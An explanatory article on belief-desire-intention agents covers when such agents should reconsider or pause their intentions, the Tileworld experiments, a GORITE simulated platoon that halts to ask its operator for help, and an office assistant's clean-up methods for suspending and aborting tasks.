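# When a BDI agent should pause its own intentions to ask a human for help

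## BDI agents and what it means to pause an intention

A belief-desire-intention agent, or BDI agent, is a computer program that chooses its actions by consulting explicit records of what it takes to be true, what it should bring about, and what it has committed itself to doing. The design comes from the philosophy of action, where Michael Bratman held that people manage their lives largely by settling on plans and letting those plans guide their later thinking. In the late 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers used his account to design machines that must act in a changing world with little time to think. *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) describes a mobile robot whose control system represented its beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) sketches a general architecture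 for such agents.

A BDI agent that works alongside people will sometimes do better to ask one of them for help than to continue alone. To ask, it usually has to pause some of its own work, wait for a reply, and then resume. Deciding when to do this is hard, partly because a main purpose of intentions is to keep the agent from repeatedly stopping its work.

### The parts of the agent and its loop

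An agent's beliefs are its picture of the world, which may be partial or wrong. Its desires are the states of affairs it aims at. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) explains that desires may conflict with one another, but the ones the agent actively pursues, its intentions, must be consistent. In practice, programmers mostly write desires as goals, and in most BDI systems they also write the plans in advance. A plan is a stored recipe of actions and subgoals for reaching a goal, with a context condition that the agent must believe is true before it can use the plan. The agent's plans form its plan library. An intention is then a goal the agent has committed to and the plan it is carrying out to reach that goal.

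The terms "belief", "desire" and "intention" come from everyday psychology, but nothing in the program has to resemble a mind. A belief may be a database entry recording that the battery is at 70 per cent.

For example, at 11:30 a.m. a delivery robot in an office building has two intentions, to take a parcel to Room 210 and to collect the outgoing post from the front desk before noon. It believes that it is carrying the parcel and that the corridor to Room 210 is open. Its plan library has two plans for parcels. The first, usable when the robot believes the way is open, is to drive to the room, announce itself, unlock its hatch and wait for someone to take the parcel. The second, usable when it believes the room is empty, is to leave the parcel at the front desk. The robot has adopted the first plan.

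*Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) describes a control loop for BDI agents. On each turn, the agent takes in a new percept and updates its beliefs. A function named "reconsider" then takes the agent's beliefs and intentions and returns true or false. If it returns true, the agent generates options, filters them into a new set of intentions, and makes a new plan if the current one is no longer suitable. Either way, the agent then executes the next action of its plan and the loop repeats. Lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) distinguish two activities in the steps that follow a true result: deliberation (deciding what to achieve) and means-ends reasoning (deciding how to achieve it).

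On one turn, the robot's sensors report a clear corridor and a position two metres further along. Its beliefs change slightly, but the change affects neither intention. Reconsider returns false, so the robot drives on without deliberating between the parcel and the post or looking at its second parcel plan.

On the next turn, the camera detects a closed fire door across the corridor. The robot drops its belief that the way is open, so the context condition of its adopted plan no longer holds. Reconsider returns true. The robot generates three options: wait at the door, go round by the floor above, or fetch the post first and come back. With noon approaching, it chooses to fetch the post, makes a plan for that, and turns round.

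The robot has now suspended the delivery, meaning that it has stopped in a way that lets it resume later. Aborting the delivery would end it for good after some clean-up, such as putting the parcel back in the sender's tray. Dropping the delivery would end it with no clean-up, leaving the parcel in the robot's hatch. Suspending and resuming safely requires its own rules. This was an agent-initiated pause because the robot itself decided to stop. If a passer-by had pressed its stop button, it would have been a user-initiated pause, and the robot would not have needed to judge anything.

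### Why an agent has intentions at all

An agent with unlimited computing power might not need the third record. If it knew what was true and what it wanted, it could in principle work out the best available action at every instant and take it. Classical decision theory describes agents roughly this way, and Bratman and colleagues grant that this may suit an agent without computing limits. Real agents take time to compute, and the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change and invalidate the assumptions it started from.

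Committing to a plan saves an agent from deliberating endlessly. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting this afternoon need not keep asking whether to attend. She can work out how to get there, dismiss options that would make her miss it, and arrange the rest of her day on the assumption that she will be there. Her plan gives her a definite problem to reason about and rules out most of the alternatives she would otherwise have to compare. But the plan only helps if she leaves it alone most of the time. Reopening the question every few minutes would bring back the endless deliberation, so Bratman and colleagues require plans to be reasonably stable, meaning that they resist reconsideration.

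van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, have a comic illustration in a household robot, Bobby. Its owner sends it out for beer. On the way it meets the owner's partner, who wants the house cleaned, and it turns back; before the mop touches the floor a friend asks it to clear snow off a car. The beer never comes. The manufacturer's later versions go wrong in other ways. One puts every task off to the last moment and reaches the shop after closing time. Another sticks to its schedule so rigidly that a three-hour cleaning job, begun at noon, costs it the two o'clock shopping and the household its dinner.

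Bobby's first version shows why it matters when an agent pauses. An agent that stops at every doubt doesn't really have intentions. Suppose the delivery robot halted whenever it was less than certain that the occupant of Room 210 was in. It would rarely be certain, so it would spend much of the morning standing in corridors, and each halt would reopen a question the intention was meant to settle.

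An agent that never paused to reconsider would be no better off, since it would drive up to the fire door and stay there. Bratman and colleagues therefore combine two mechanisms. A filter discards options that conflict with the agent's existing plans. A filter override lists the conditions under which some part of a plan "is to be suspended and weighed against some other option". Pausing has thus been part of the design from the start, although they had in mind a pause in which the agent does its own thinking.

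They test the idea on an imaginary repair robot, Rosie, which sets off to fix a computer display with a replacement picture tube. In one scenario, Rosie finds that somebody has merely turned the contrast down. It reconsiders its plan, turns the contrast up and saves a tube, so reconsidering was worthwhile. In another, the old tube turns out to be repairable. After a complicated comparison of repair and replacement, Rosie chooses repair, which is slightly better. The improvement was worth less than the time spent deciding, so Rosie should have fitted the new tube and moved on. In a third, Rosie notices a spare tube of a slightly different kind and ignores it, although the spare was a little better. Ignoring it was still right if thinking about it would have kept Rosie from something important, but wrong if the thinking would have been quick and harmless.

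Rosie needs an override that fires in the first scenario but not in the second. Bratman and colleagues deny that anyone can build one that always gets this right. Making the override less sensitive reduces wasted thought but causes the robot to miss more of the changes worth making, and making it more sensitive does the opposite. They add in a footnote that if an agent deliberated about a new option only when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile switch, its designer might as well have it switch at once, since the trigger would already have identified the switch as worthwhile.

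### The reconsider function

In the loop, the reconsider function does the work that Bratman and colleagues gave to the override. Ideally it would return true exactly when deliberation would change the agent's intentions. To approximate this, Schut and Wooldridge borrow a method from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who had proposed treating deliberation as one more action, with a value that the agent can compare with the value of simply getting on. Write *d* for an act of deliberation. Its estimated value is

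V(*d*) = Δ(*d*) − TC(|*d*|).

Here Δ(*d*) is the benefit of deliberating, which is how much better the action chosen afterward would be than the default action, the next step of the current plan. TC(|*d*|) is the time cost, which depends only on how long the deliberation lasts. The agent deliberates when the value is positive and otherwise acts.

If the delivery robot deliberated in a clear corridor, it would almost certainly decide to drive on. Deliberating would take time and bring almost no benefit, so the robot should keep moving. At the fire door, the default action is useless, so almost any alternative would be much better.

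However, the agent cannot know Δ(*d*) until it has deliberated, so it has to estimate the benefit from what it knows about how often its surroundings change. Schut and Wooldridge assume that somebody has supplied those statistics and that they stay fixed, and they concede that these are strong assumptions.

The estimate must also take little computation. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Cariani makes this a condition on any rule for reconsidering, because if the check takes as much computation as full deliberation, the agent may as well deliberate every time. He also separates the question of when an agent should reopen an intention from the question of how it should revise its plans if it then changes its mind. Reopening an intention does not commit the agent to any revision. For example, the delivery robot could have considered its options at the fire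 door and decided to wait there.

### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

How often it is worthwhile for an agent to reconsider its intentions is partly an empirical question. Pollack and Ringuette (1990) studied it in *Introducing The Tileworld*, using a simulated robot in an unpredictable simulated environment built for the purpose. Both were adjustable, so they could test different reasoning strategies in different surroundings. The Tileworld is a grid with obstacles, tiles and holes. The agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes, which appear and disappear while it works. When a new hole appears, the agent must either continue towards the old one or stop and reconsider, and any agent with intentions faces the same kind of choice. Pollack and Ringuette had the agent reconsider whenever the new hole was worth more than the old one by a set margin.

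Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a variant of this world and treated reconsideration purely as a question of timing. In Cariani's account of their study, a cautious agent deliberated at every clock tick, a bold agent deliberated again only after finishing what it was doing, and a third kind deliberated after a fixed number of ticks. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they spent no time reconsidering, but cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. Cariani prefers the word "stubborn" to "bold", because changing one's plans may well be the bolder course.

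Schut and Wooldridge simplified the game further. Their agent moved about a 20-by-20 grid, one square at a time in any of eight directions, and scored ten points for each hole it reached. A new hole appeared every 60 to 240 time steps and lasted for 240 to 960. They varied the world's dynamism, meaning the rate at which the world acts relative to the agent, from 1 to 80, and set the time needed to form a plan to 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps. Each of the 25 trials ran for 15,000 steps. They measured effectiveness, the agent's score divided by the highest achievable score. The bold agent never replanned while carrying out a plan, and the cautious one replanned before every action.

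When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds, and the cautious agent overtook it at a dynamism of about 28. If a hole's lifetime runs on the world's clock, as the definition of dynamism suggests, then at 28 a hole lasts for between 9 and 34 of the agent's moves, on a board that takes up to 19 moves to cross. Around that point, an agent that doesn't reconsider its intention will often arrive after the hole has disappeared.

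When planning takes time, the cautious agent's performance drops the most. If each plan takes four time steps, the agent spends four steps planning for every step it moves, so it stands still for four fifths of the run.

Schut and Wooldridge added a third, adaptive agent, which used the reconsider function to decide for itself when to deliberate. It kept heading for its target hole while the distance to that hole was below a threshold. The threshold was the agent's average distance from all the squares on the board, divided by the number of new holes it estimated had appeared since it last deliberated. If the average distance is ten squares and the agent estimates that two holes have appeared, the threshold is five, so an agent three squares from its target keeps going and one eight squares away stops to deliberate. When planning took no time, this agent beat both of the others at every level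 of dynamism. As planning time increased, its lead in effectiveness over the bold agent almost vanished, though it made far fewer moves. Schut and Wooldridge count this as a success, but it is one only if moving uses up something of value, such as a robot's battery charge.

The longer planning took, the sooner the adaptive agent broke off its current plan to replan, although one might expect slower planning to make it replan less. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more happens in the world during a long period of planning, so a plan is more likely to need replacing.

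The general pattern in these results looks solid. Schut and Wooldridge repeated their own earlier experiments and got identical results, and Cariani, who is critical of the rules themselves, thinks that many of the lessons survive in more refined models. The adaptive rule gives weaker support for any particular way of deciding when to reconsider because, as Cariani objects, it ignores how much a hole is worth and how near a new one lies. Ignoring a hole's worth hardly matters on a board where every hole scores ten, but it would matter almost anywhere else. Cariani proposes that an agent should reopen an intention when a conflicting option is much better in at least one respect that the agent can check with little or no effort, with a separate threshold for each respect. For the delivery robot, those respects might be minutes saved or distance to travel. He has not yet tested the proposal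 in simulation.

### When someone else does the deliberating

In all of these experiments, when the agent stops to think, it works out the answer itself. Thinking takes a known number of time steps and produces the right answer, since Schut and Wooldridge's agent always picks the nearest hole and the fastest route to it.

The delivery robot at the fire door may need a fact it cannot work out for itself, such as whether the door will be shut for five minutes or all day. If the caretaker knows, the robot can send her a help request, which is a message whose answer it needs before it continues the delivery. Like any pause, this is worthwhile only if the likely improvement exceeds the cost, but the costs are now of a different kind. The interruption cost is what the request takes from the caretaker in time, attention and disrupted work, since she may be up a ladder fixing a light. Schut and Wooldridge's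 formula has no term for this cost because an agent that deliberates alone disturbs nobody. The waiting cost is what is lost while the delivery stands still. The robot cannot calculate it from the length of the pause because it doesn't know whether she will reply in ten seconds or after lunch. By the time she answers, the door may be open again, and she may also be thinking of a different door.

The robot has one advantage over the Tileworld agent, which cannot move while it plans. It can suspend only the delivery and fetch the post while it waits. Or it can choose not to wait and send a notification, which needs no reply, saying that the parcel will be late. This avoids the delay but gives the robot no new information about the door. If the robot can hand the choice of route to the caretaker and take it back when she is busy, the arrangement has adjustable autonomy, meaning that the share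 of decisions left to the agent can change while it is running.

A reconsider function for such a robot needs three possible results: carry on, deliberate, or ask for help. The designer then has to decide when the function should return "ask", which intentions the robot should pause while it waits, and what it should do if the caretaker has not replied by noon.

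## A simulated platoon that stops and asks its operator

War games often include computer-controlled troops, and one operator may manage several groups of them. In *Application of the GORITE BDI Framework to Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Noorunnisa, Jarvis and colleagues (2019) built BDI agents for such a game and required them to be able to stop for help. In their example, a platoon moving along a route detects enemy movement, halts, and waits for the operator to decide what happens next.

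The example comes from a larger scenario in which an infantry company with armoured carriers attacks an enemy formation. A company agent plans the attack. It picks one platoon to give fire support and two to assault, sets their routes, and changes the plan if necessary. Without the agent, a human operator, known to war-gamers as a puckster, would do the same work under the direction of the military staff playing the game.

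### The six requirements

Noorunnisa and colleagues begin by saying that a person should be able to pause some or all of the intentions of a BDI agent on the same team, inspect or change them, and then let them resume. They add that the agent should be able to pause its own intentions "if it determines that assistance from a human team member is required". They derive six requirements from this.

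| Requirement | What must be possible | SAT level |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | The user starts a goal | 0 |
| R1 | The user pauses a particular goal and resumes it | 0 |
| R2 | The user inspects the current beliefs that bear on a goal and changes them if appropriate | 1 |
| R3 | The user inspects past beliefs connected with a goal | 2 |
| R4 | The user inspects the agent's committed goals and adds, deletes or reorders them | 1 |
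| R5 | The agent pauses a goal | 0 |

The last column refers to the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues set out in a 2014 report for the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. The model divides what an agent should show its supervisor into three levels. Level 1 covers what is going on and what the agent is trying to achieve, Level 2 covers its reasons, and Level 3 covers what the supervisor should expect to happen. A platoon's display might show its route through the valley (Level 1), its reason for avoiding the ridge, which it believes the enemy is watching (Level 2), and its expected arrival in twenty minutes (Level 3). *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* summarises the simulation experiments in which Chen's group tried the model with human operators. Noorunnisa and colleagues credit such displays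 with improving operators' performance and their trust in the automation.

Noorunnisa and colleagues added Level 0 to the SAT model for the abilities that the others depend on. For example, an operator has to pause an agent before reading its beliefs and correcting one of them. They left Level 3 for later work, and none of the six requirements reaches it.

R1 and R5 both concern pausing, but the user can pause and resume a goal, whereas the agent can only pause one. The wording is consistent throughout the paper, so the difference is probably deliberate. It makes sense if the agent stops because it needs something that only the person can supply, since an agent that could resume at any time could do so before the person answered.

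R5 also fits the SAT model less well than R2, R3 and R4 do. The model was a guide to what an operator should see, and those three all give the operator something to look at, but a help request requires the operator to act. Level 1 would cover the request only if the designer counted "this platoon is waiting for you" as part of what is going on. *Human-agent collaboration* (2019), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, had dealt only with users who inspect and change an agent's beliefs, so having the agent ask for help was new.

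### Whether older BDI systems can pause

Noorunnisa and colleagues argue that traditional BDI systems are poorly suited to these requirements. They trace the problem to a simplification that Rao and Georgeff made in the 1990s so that BDI agents would run fast enough to be useful. In the simplified design, a goal is an event. The agent waits for a goal event, selects a plan based on its beliefs, executes it, updates its beliefs and waits again. The event disappears after it triggers the plan, and the agent's intentions are just the plans it is running.

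If the delivery robot worked this way, "take the parcel to Room 210" would be an event that triggers a plan. The robot would drive off, but the program would have no entry for the goal itself, so a supervisor could not look it up, delete it or rank it below delivering the post. Noorunnisa and colleagues add that the traditional design provides no way to interrupt a plan and does not separate an agent's private beliefs from those it shares with others working on the same goal.

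The charge about interruption is too strong, because at least two of the three traditional systems they name, PRS, dMARS and JACK, could suspend work. *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System* (Georgeff and Ingrand, 1989) describes three possible states for intentions in PRS, the Procedural Reasoning System, which is the ancestor of the family. An intention can be active, suspended, or conditionally suspended, meaning halted until a stated condition holds. In the paper's application, handling faults on the space shuttle, one intention might stay suspended until the pressure in a fuel tank fell below a threshold while the system worked on something else. dMARS, the successor to PRS, labels each plan in progress as active or inactive, and *A Formal Specification of dMARS* (d'Inverno, Kinny and colleagues, 1998) defines "inactive" as temporarily suspended. Two later BDI systems, Jason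 and Jadex, also offer suspension, according to the Jason manual page *Class suspend* and *Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2008).

However, Thangarajah and colleagues also found that very few goal-based agent systems had any such mechanism, so the complaint was true of most of the field. In their discussion, Noorunnisa and colleagues concede that a programmer could write checks for an operator's pause into the individual plans of a traditional system. They still object that without an explicit record of intentions, a person who has halted the agent cannot easily see or edit what it was doing. This objection does not apply to every system, since PRS kept its intentions in an explicit structure, and a Jason program can test whether a goal is suspended and why, as the manual page *Class suspended* shows.

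The older machinery would have been enough for an agent that only needs to stop one intention and ask a question. Lasting goals matter more to the operator, who can give a better answer after seeing a list of what else the platoon intends to do, and may want to reply by changing that list.

### How GORITE halts a goal

GORITE is an open-source Java framework for programming teams of BDI agents. A programmer describes an agent's behaviour as a tree of goals and subgoals, with extra nodes that sequence subgoals, repeat them, choose between them or run them in parallel. Every node is an object in the program, so it can still be inspected after execution begins. A separate component, the executor, goes through the tree and runs each goal in turn.

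GORITE keeps the agent's current and planned intentions in a list called the ToDo group. In each short time slice, the executor advances only the intention at the top of the list, but a rule can reorder the list beforehand so that several intentions take turns. Noorunnisa and colleagues assign R1, R4 and R5 to this list because pausing a goal and editing the agent's goals are operations on it.

GORITE stores beliefs about a particular piece of work in a table called the data context, which everyone taking part in that work shares. For a moving platoon, the table holds its path. Each entry can have several values, so the program can keep old values beside the current one, and an operator can see what the agent believed earlier. The data context therefore covers R2 and R3. For R0, a GORITE component adds a goal to the ToDo group when some event occurs, such as a click on a start button.

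When the executor runs a goal, the goal returns "passed", "failed" or "blocked". A blocked goal is unfinished, and the executor comes back to it later. The program therefore needs only a goal that keeps returning "blocked" to pause an agent.

The path-following goal first copies the list of waypoints into the data context, then repeats three steps: travel one segment, check whether that segment ended at the final destination, and run a checkpoint. The checkpoint reads a record called the execution object, which holds the latest request for the goal (start, pause or continue) and the goal's state (running, paused or idle).

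If the operator asks for a pause when the platoon is halfway between its second and third waypoints, the latest request changes to "pause", but the platoon keeps going because nothing reads the request until the next checkpoint. At the third waypoint, the checkpoint reads the request, changes the state to paused, records the change and returns "blocked". It returns "blocked" again each time the executor comes back to it. When the operator asks the platoon to continue, the checkpoint sets the state to running and returns "passed", and the platoon starts its next segment.

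The printed code for the checkpoint appears to contain a mistake. It handles "pause" and "continue" and treats any other request as an error, although every goal begins with the request set to "start". As printed, the code would make a platoon that nobody had paused fail at its first waypoint. In the accompanying explanation, the checkpoint passes when no request is outstanding, and the working program presumably did that.

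Noorunnisa and colleagues call this controlled suspension, because the agent can stop only at points the programmer has chosen. A platoon that has reached a waypoint has finished one movement and not begun the next, so its task is easy to suspend and resume there. But waiting for a waypoint delays the halt. If every segment takes ten minutes and the request comes at a random moment, the platoon travels for another five minutes on average. The average delay is longer when segments are uneven. If two-minute and eighteen-minute segments alternate, the average segment is still ten minutes long, but most requests arrive during a long one, so the average delay is 8.2 minutes. A designer who wants a prompt halt should therefore space checkpoints by time as well as by place.

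GORITE also allows uncontrolled suspension. The programmer attaches a checkpoint to the ToDo group itself, and the checkpoint runs at every time step and whenever an intention is added or removed. The agent can then stop almost anywhere, possibly halfway across a river. Stopping mid-step may also require clean-up, which stopping at a waypoint avoids. Noorunnisa and colleagues describe this option but did not use it.

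### The operator steps in

Three short vignettes, V1 to V3, demonstrate the system. In V1, a single platoon is following its waypoints when the operator asks for a pause. The platoon halts at the next waypoint, and the operator opens the data context, enters a different path and lets the platoon continue. The platoon's goal is still to follow its path. The operator has changed only a belief that the goal depends on, so V1 exercises R0 to R3 but not R4.

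Noorunnisa and colleagues give no reason for the change of path. Perhaps the operator has heard that a bridge is down, or wants to try something else. A user-initiated pause works equally well whatever the reason.

In V2, three platoons follow three paths at once, and the operator redirects one of them. Each platoon's goal has its own execution object and control window, so the operator can halt one platoon without touching the controls of the others. But the operator now has three routes to watch, and may well be looking at the wrong one when something goes wrong.

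### The platoon asks

In V3, the platoon from V1 detects enemy movement and asks its operator for advice. The operator tells it to carry out a waiting goal, after which it resumes its original path.

To let the platoon notice the enemy, Noorunnisa and colleagues rebuilt the step in which it travels a segment as a loop with two parts. In the first part, the platoon observes its surroundings and then moves. The second part is a handler that runs only if the first part fails. Detecting the enemy counts as a failure, so when the observing goal picks out an observation of interest, it returns "failed", the platoon skips the move, and the handler runs. The researchers chose this arrangement for simplicity and mention that observing could instead run in parallel with moving.

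The handler sets the latest request in the execution object to "pause", as though the operator had requested it. It also updates the operator's control window and adds a checkpoint to the top of the agent's ToDo group. It makes the goal keep returning "blocked" until someone resumes or removes it.

The operator can now open a window that lists the goals available to the platoon and the goals already in its ToDo group. The operator picks the waiting goal from the first list and fills in a form with its details, and the program places the goal at the top of the ToDo group. The platoon waits, then returns to its path. The operator could instead have removed the path goal or moved another goal to the top.

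In V3 the operator gives an order, whereas in V1 the operator supplied a belief, and this affects what the agent can do with the help. If the caretaker tells the delivery robot that the fire door will open in five minutes, the robot can work out whether to wait or to fetch the post, and it can use the same fact for a second parcel. If she only tells it to wait five minutes, it has no reason to expect the door to be open afterwards. Similarly, the platoon has waited as instructed but has learned nothing about the enemy. If the troops are still in view when it sets off again, the observing goal may well fail again and trigger a second request to the operator. To prevent this, the programmer would have to make the agent record which sightings the operator has already dealt with.

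The path goal resumes when the waiting goal is complete, but the handler keeps it blocked until someone resumes it. Noorunnisa and colleagues do not explain whether the operator has to press a button at that point or whether finishing the wait is enough. This hardly matters in a demonstration with one platoon, but in a real exercise an operator who thought the platoon would restart by itself could leave it stopped.

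### The two kinds of pause compared

Both kinds of pause end with a goal that returns "blocked" and an operator who can inspect and edit it. They differ in how they begin and in what information the people and programs have at that moment. In the table, "inferred" marks points that follow from the design but that Noorunnisa and colleagues do not discuss.

| | User-initiated pause (R1) | Agent-initiated pause (R5) |
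|---|---|---|
| Who notices the problem | The operator | The agent, through its observing goal |
| What each side knows | The operator knows the reason for the halt; the agent has only the request (inferred) | The agent has the observation that stopped it; the operator may know more about the battle but must first find out what the agent detected (inferred) |
| When the halt takes effect | At the next checkpoint, which is the next waypoint | When the observing goal fails, which can be between waypoints (inferred) |
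| Who must act next | The operator, who is already dealing with the matter | The operator, who may be busy elsewhere (inferred) |
| Who resumes the goal | The operator | The operator, directly or by giving the agent something else to do first |
| How it can fail | The operator does not notice the problem, or notices too late (inferred) | The agent does not recognise that it needs help, or asks too often (inferred) |

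The row on knowledge has the most consequences for design. When the operator pauses the platoon to change its path, the agent does not need the reason, because the operator will also supply the new path. When the platoon stops itself, the operator has to decide what to do but starts with less information about the immediate situation than the agent has. The agent therefore has to report what it detected, where, and which of its goals is paused. Of the four steps in the handler, only the update to the control window reaches the operator, and Noorunnisa and colleagues do not specify what the window displays. If it only changed from "running" to "paused", the operator would have to work out that the platoon needed a decision.

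An operator's request comes from outside and has to wait until the agent can safely stop. When the agent starts the pause itself, it can look before each movement and halt before making it. This suits V3, where the next movement might take the platoon into enemy fire. The agent also has to be able to stay wherever it halts, because an enemy can appear anywhere along the route, whereas the designer can choose waypoint checkpoints in advance.

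An operator who pauses a platoon is already attending to it, but an agent that pauses itself can't be sure anyone is. The platoon in V3 waits indefinitely for someone to resume or remove its goal. The manual page *Class ConcurrentInternalAction* explains that a Jason programmer can set a maximum time for an intention to wait for a user's answer. The programmer must still decide what the agent should do when that time runs out, and standing still may be the worst choice for a platoon that has just found the enemy.

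A team might do well to have both kinds of pause, because they fail in different ways. If the operator misses one problem in five and the agent misses one in four, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one problem in twenty. In practice their misses are likely to be related, because a well-hidden enemy is hard for either to detect, and an operator who has come to expect the platoon to call may watch its route less closely. The second safeguard would then help less than this calculation suggests, and its benefit would depend on the operator knowing which problems the agent can detect.

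Having both also creates a problem. In the design as described, the operator's requests and the agent's own go into the same entry of the execution object, and each new request replaces the last. Suppose the operator asks for a pause to check the map, and the platoon then detects the enemy and also sets the entry to "pause". The operator finds nothing wrong with the map and asks the platoon to continue. That request would end both pauses, and the operator would have dismissed a request for help without reading it. A separate entry recording who asked for each pause, and why, would prevent this. It would also let a researcher count how often each side had stopped the work.

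### What the demonstration leaves open

Noorunnisa and colleagues set out to show that GORITE could support all six requirements. The vignettes are good evidence that it can, but of little else, as the researchers acknowledge. The vignettes ran separately from the war game's realistic simulated terrain. The user enters only the number of waypoints and the program makes up the rest, while "travelling" a segment means waiting for a set time. The researchers ran no experiments with operators, which they regard as necessary but outside the scope of their project, so they did not measure whether an operator would notice the platoon's request, understand it or answer it well.

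Related experiments with real operators give some reason not to assume that letting the machine take the initiative helps. In *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023), operators remotely controlled a mobile robot in an experiment inspired by search and rescue. Performance in a pure navigation task was the same whether only the human could change the robot's level of autonomy or the robot could change it too. Operators also appeared to get better with practice, both at navigating and at a second task meant to distract them, so an experiment comparing the two kinds of pause would have to ensure that participants had equal training. The result bears only indirectly on V3, because a robot that changes its own level of autonomy is not necessarily asking anyone a question.

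Asking for help was more central to an experiment with robots that assemble structures. In *Results in Sliding Autonomy for Multi-robot Spatial Assembly*, Heger, Hiatt and colleagues (2005) let the robots do as much as they could, while human operators took over tasks that were hard to automate or helped when the robots failed. The combination was as reliable as remote control and kept the efficiency of autonomous robots, but the mental demand on the operator rose in direct proportion to the gain in efficiency. An operator with three platoons might find the same, and V3 does not calculate whether a particular question is worth the mental demand it places on the operator.

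V3 also leaves the condition for asking almost entirely to the programmer. In Noorunnisa and colleagues' requirements, the agent pauses when it determines that it needs a human's help, but in their account of the program, it pauses when it meets a situation that it is "unable to deal with". These conditions often coincide, but not always. A platoon that finds its road blocked can deal with the situation if it has a usable plan for going round through the woods, but it badly needs help if the operator knows that the woods are mined. A platoon with no way across a flooded valley cannot deal with its situation, but an operator who knows of no crossing either can only tell it to give up.

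The program tests for an observation of interest, and the programmer decided beforehand that enemy movement would be one. In terms of the reconsider function, the agent returns "ask" only when it observes enemy movement, and otherwise carries on. It doesn't estimate whether the operator would know more than it does, or how much a better decision would be worth.

Setting the sensitivity of such a trigger poses the same difficulty that Bratman and colleagues found with their repair robot. If the programmer widens the trigger from enemy movement to any movement, the platoon will halt for farmers and cattle. Narrowing it to enemy troops within a hundred metres may mean the platoon asks only after the enemy has seen it. Either setting might suit a particular exercise, but somebody has to choose it for that exercise, and do the same for minefields, breakdowns, lost radio contact and every other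 event that might call for the operator. Noorunnisa and colleagues expect the difficulty to grow with the task, writing that GORITE may supply the basic building blocks but that it is not yet clear how to construct agents from them for more complex problems.

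## An office assistant that suspends and resumes its tasks

If a software assistant asks a manager to approve something and then suspends the task, the manager still has a request to deal with. A platoon that GORITE's checkpoint halts at a waypoint leaves nothing to clean up. *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2015) works out what an agent should do about such unfinished matters when it suspends, resumes or abandons a piece of work. The paper expressly sets aside why and when an agent should stop.

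### Alice's paper

In their example, an office worker named Alice wants to publish a paper at a conference, and her assistant, CALO, supports her. CALO was a real research project, but the scenario is hypothetical. CALO's plan has five subgoals: get a paper number for the company's records, track Alice's progress on the abstract, obtain clearance to publish, track her progress on the paper, and handle the submission. It pursues these in order, except that it seeks clearance while Alice writes the paper. To obtain clearance, CALO sends Alice's manager the abstract and the conference details, waits for a response, and checks that it is positive.

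While CALO is waiting for the manager, something more important comes up, and Alice tells CALO to suspend the submission. The company allows only active work to hold a clearance, so CALO has to tell the manager that Alice no longer needs one. When she finishes the other job, she tells CALO to resume, and CALO sends the manager a new request. Later, travel problems rule out the conference, and Alice tells CALO to abort the submission. CALO cancels the second clearance request and tells the registry that the paper number is obsolete.

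Alice makes all three decisions, so the pause is user-initiated. Harland and colleagues note that the decision could just as well come from the agent's own deliberation, and two of their variations come closer to this. In one, CALO works out that Alice cannot afford both a new laptop and the conference, and suggests that she abort the submission. In the other, Alice is promoted to a rank that needs no clearance, and CALO aborts its clearance plan without instructions and registers a form instead. CALO does not decide that it needs a person's help in either variation.

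In their 2008 paper on suspension, Thangarajah and the same three colleagues had said more about the reasons for suspending a goal. They list situations in which it could be rational, such as two goals competing for the same money, a change of priorities, or the lack of any usable plan. Their example of having no usable plan comes close to a help request. CALO's only plan for getting Alice's travel authorised goes through the Human Resources office, and the officer is on holiday. CALO can suspend the booking until the officer returns, whereas a simpler agent would declare that the booking had failed. But the list contains no rule for choosing between suspending a goal, aborting it and carrying on.

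### Clean-up methods

In some older BDI systems, a programmer can give a plan a failure method, which is code that runs if the plan fails. Harland and colleagues add optional abort, suspend and resume methods. For Alice's paper, these are mostly empty.

| Plan | Abort method | Suspend method | Resume method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the submission | Cancel the paper number | None | None |
| Obtain clearance | Cancel the clearance request | Cancel the clearance request | Send the clearance request |
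| Track the writing of the paper | None | None | None |

If a plan has no suspend method, the agent by default saves the plan's current state, starts no further steps, and suspends any subgoals in progress.

These methods do not reverse what the agent has done. CALO can't unsend a message that the manager has already read, but it can send a second one that makes the first harmless. A method can be any program, including one that sets new goals. Instead of suspending a plan, a suspend method can abort it if it would be easy to restart, or let it finish if it takes little time and uses no resources. The 2008 paper also shows how to let one subgoal continue while the work around it stops, so that CALO could finish entering Alice's details for a conference after she had put the rest of her registration on hold.

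Harland and colleagues assume that clean-up methods always finish and never fail, because otherwise each would need its own clean-up method, and so on without end. They admit this is unrealistic. If a clean-up method does fail, the agent simply stops running it. For example, if CALO's cancellation bounced, the manager would keep considering a request Alice no longer cares about.

### Parents and children

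Alice's instruction can arrive at any moment, so CALO may have finished some subgoals, be working on others and not have begun the rest. It therefore suspends the submission in two passes. In the first, it freezes the submission goal and all the active goals and plans beneath it by tagging them as inactive. It lets any action already under way finish, because Harland and colleagues treat single actions as indivisible. In the second pass, CALO works from the top down, changing each tag to suspended and running each plan's suspend method. It starts with the submission goal and its plan, then deals with the clearance goal and its plan, at which point it sends the cancellation, and finishes with the goal and plan for tracking the paper.

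CALO suspends parents before their children because a parent's suspend method may determine what happens to the children. If the method for the submission plan aborted everything below it, any work CALO had done to suspend the clearance plan first would be wasted. CALO also resumes tasks from the top down.

When CALO aborts the submission, the command again comes from above, but the clean-up runs from the bottom up. A parent has to wait until its children have finished their abort methods, so CALO cancels the clearance request first and the paper number afterwards. This order may matter here, since a message cancelling the clearance request would presumably quote the paper number.

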